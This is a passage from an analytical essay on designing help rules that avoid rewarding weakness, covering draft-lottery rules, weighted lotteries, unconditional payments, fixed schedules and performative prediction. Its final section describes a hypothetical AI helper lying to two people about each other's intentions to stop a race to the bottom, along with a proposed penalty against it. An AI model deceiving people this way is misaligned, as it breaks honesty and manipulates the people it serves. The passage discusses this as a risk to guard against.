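The Professional Women's Hockey League uses a different rule, the Gold Plan. Once a team can no longer reach the playoffs, its wins start to count toward a better draft pick. Weak teams are eliminated earlier, so they have more games left to win. But *Reducing the Incentive to Tank* (Benesh, 2026) points out that a team can still gain by losing until it is eliminated and then trying to win.

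Benesh proposes making that moment impossible to know in advance. In basketball, a team's wins would start to count once it had lost more games than the sixth-placed team in its conference loses over the whole season. In full seasons since 2000, the sixth-placed team has lost between 28 and 41 games, so a team that has lost about 35 can't be sure whether it should want to win its next game. A team would still gain from losing early in the season, but after its 42nd defeat it would almost certainly want to win.

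Applied to past results, Benesh's rule would have moved Utah and Philadelphia, which critics often accused of tanking in 2024–25, down six and nine places in the draft order. It would also have moved Houston, which won exactly half of its games in 2023–24, from twelfth into the top two. Teams played these seasons under other rules, so the figures don't show how they would have responded to Benesh's. But Houston's rise does show the main drawback of rewarding wins, which is that it makes it harder for a really bad team to get help.

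### How much priority last place can have

For a single gift, we can calculate how strongly a lottery can favour the weaker person before self-sabotage becomes worthwhile. Suppose the gift is worth 8 units and Ana cares only about her average result. Destroying one unit of what she has benefits her only if it raises her chance of winning by more than an eighth. The lottery can therefore give the weaker person a chance of one half plus slightly less than an eighth for each unit of the gap between them, reaching certainty at a gap of just over 4. Ana then loses on average by destroying anything, whatever Ben does, which prevents a race to the bottom.

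If Ana has 10 units and Ben has 9, Ben gets the gift about 62 percent of the time. Strict maximin would always give it to him, so the drawback of removing the incentive is that Ana, who is better off, gets it about 38 percent of the time. When the gap is more than about 4 units, Ben always gets the gift, as under maximin.

Hiding is much harder to discourage. If Ana can recover 90 percent of what she hides, she loses only 0.1 for each unit hidden, so the lottery can raise her chance by at most 1/80 per unit without rewarding hiding. Ben's chance when he is one unit behind then falls to about 51 percent. If Ana loses nothing by hiding, the lottery can't take measured power into account without rewarding it.

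### Unconditional help

Giving everyone the same help removes the reward for looking or being weak, and the helper doesn't have to inspect anyone's belongings or judge their motives. People may still do a little less because they have more, as the guaranteed-income experiments suggest. If the helper funds the help by taxing earnings, the tax also discourages effort, as in the calculation of the maximin tax rate.

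The drawback is that most of the help goes to people who need it less. Suppose two people have 2 units each, eight have 20 each, and the helper has 30 to give. The table shows how much each of the two poorest gets if some of the other eight convince the helper that they have nothing.

| How many of the eight claim to have nothing | Help under levelling | Help under equal payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 3 |
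| 4 | 3.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 3 |

If everyone is honest, levelling gives the poorest five times as much as equal payments do, and equal payments would have to cost 150 units to match it. Equal payments are better for the poorest only when at least five of the eight lie. The poorest then do badly under levelling because they report having 2 units, while the liars claim to have none. If the liars also claimed to have 2 units, levelling would give the poorest at least 3, even if all eight lied.

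So a designer who cares only about the worst-off should not give up targeting because of cheating alone unless cheating is common. The case for equal payments is stronger if people respond to targeting by destroying resources or not building them, since the helper may then have less to distribute in later years. A designer could also give everyone the same payment and add in-kind help for needs that are hard to fake.

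### Announcing the rule in advance

All of these rules work better if people know them and trust the helper to follow them. Heitzig and Potham's result on commitment, in which the AI binds itself so that a person can plan, depends on there being only one person. Their proof compares a person who knows the AI's policy with one who has to guess. The AI acts identically in both cases, so knowing the policy can only improve the person's chance of attaining any given goal. With two people this no longer follows, because Ben may also change his behaviour when he learns the policy, which can reduce Ana's chances.

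The race to the bottom, for example, starts only because Ana and Ben both know that the gift goes to whoever has less. If neither knew, both would keep their 10 units.

Keeping the rule secret is an unreliable solution because secrecy rarely lasts. Colombian officials obtained the secret scoring formula within a few years, and people could work out a rule as simple as "help whoever has least" by watching who gets help. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI generally couldn't explain every detail of a complicated policy. A simple rule is therefore easier to plan around, but also easier to exploit. It is safer to publish a rule that still works when everyone understands it, such as a lottery that gives the weaker person only a limited advantage.

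### Fixed schedules and help decided case by case

A schedule set in advance lets people plan and keeps them from creating a need that the helper then has to meet, though help decided case by case can respond to a fire or an illness. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben started with 4 units of power each. Under levelling, neither built and each ended with 9 units, but when each received a fixed 5 units, both built and each ended with 15.

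Suppose a fire then destroys what Ana built. On the fixed schedule she has 4 + 5 = 9 units, the same power that each of them has under levelling. She is still worse off than under levelling, because she made the effort for nothing. But a designer who looks only at the lowest level of power can't object to the schedule on her account.

The schedule could also cover events that nobody can cause. Index insurance pays farmers when a weather station records a drought, however their own crops did, so they gain nothing by neglecting their fields. A helper could likewise give more to everyone in a flooded district. Ana would still get nothing extra after a fire in her own house, because the helper would have to find out how it started.

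A schedule also works only if the helper keeps to it once people have acted, despite the temptation to level. The helper can avoid relying on a promise by handing over all the help before Ana decides whether to build. If it can't take anything back, it then has nothing left to reward her for being idle, but it also has nothing left to help with the fire.

### Planning for the helper's own failure

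In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI should plan as if it might stop working at any time, so that it doesn't make people too dependent on it. They also suggest a version in which the AI takes into account that it might become corrupted and work against human power.

Suppose the helper can either do a job for Ana, which gives her eight outcomes while it works but only one if it fails, or teach her, which gives her four outcomes either way. At one future moment, with the formula's parameters for aversion to inequality and risk set to 1, the helper compares the average of one divided by the number of outcomes under each option and prefers the option with the lower average. It therefore prefers to teach her if the chance of failure is more than one in seven.

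Under a worst-off-first rule, a helper that plans for its own failure still rewards weakness. It will notice sooner when Ana's unaided skills decline, so it will also move her up the ranking sooner.

The possibility that the help will stop gives Ana a reason of her own to stay strong. In a levelled group of a thousand, she loses only 0.001 units when she lets a unit of power lapse. If there is a 5 percent chance that the help will stop, her expected loss is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051 units, which is roughly fifty times as much. Telling people honestly that the help might end would therefore weaken the incentive to let power lapse, provided they believed it.

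### Predictions that change behaviour

A helper could try to predict how people will respond to its rule and choose the rule accordingly. This is difficult because its predictions affect the help it gives, which affects what people do. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction.

Suppose people would need 2 units of help if they expected none, and they build half a unit less for each unit of need the helper predicts. If the helper starts by predicting a need of 2, it observes a need of 3. It then predicts 3 and observes 3.5, and after more rounds its prediction settles at 4. That prediction is accurate, but half of the need exists only because people expected help. If each predicted unit reduced building by a full unit or more, the predictions would rise without limit.

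The helper can't detect this problem by checking its predictions against results. It has to ask what people would need under a different rule, which it has never observed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that AI systems will sometimes have to make performative predictions, and suggest that asking these counterfactual questions might help. They don't develop the suggestion, and a designer would need experiments like the one in Kenya to find out how people respond.

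An AI that predicts people's responses well could also manipulate them. Heitzig and Potham warn that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave them with less power. In the race to the bottom, the helper could tell Ana that Ben is about to destroy more than 8 units, and tell Ben the same about her. Both would drop out without destroying anything, so the lowest level would stay at 10. The lie would probably work only once. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for gaps between people's beliefs about each other's behaviour and its own model's predictions. With a large enough penalty, the helper would have to stop the race by changing who gets the gift.
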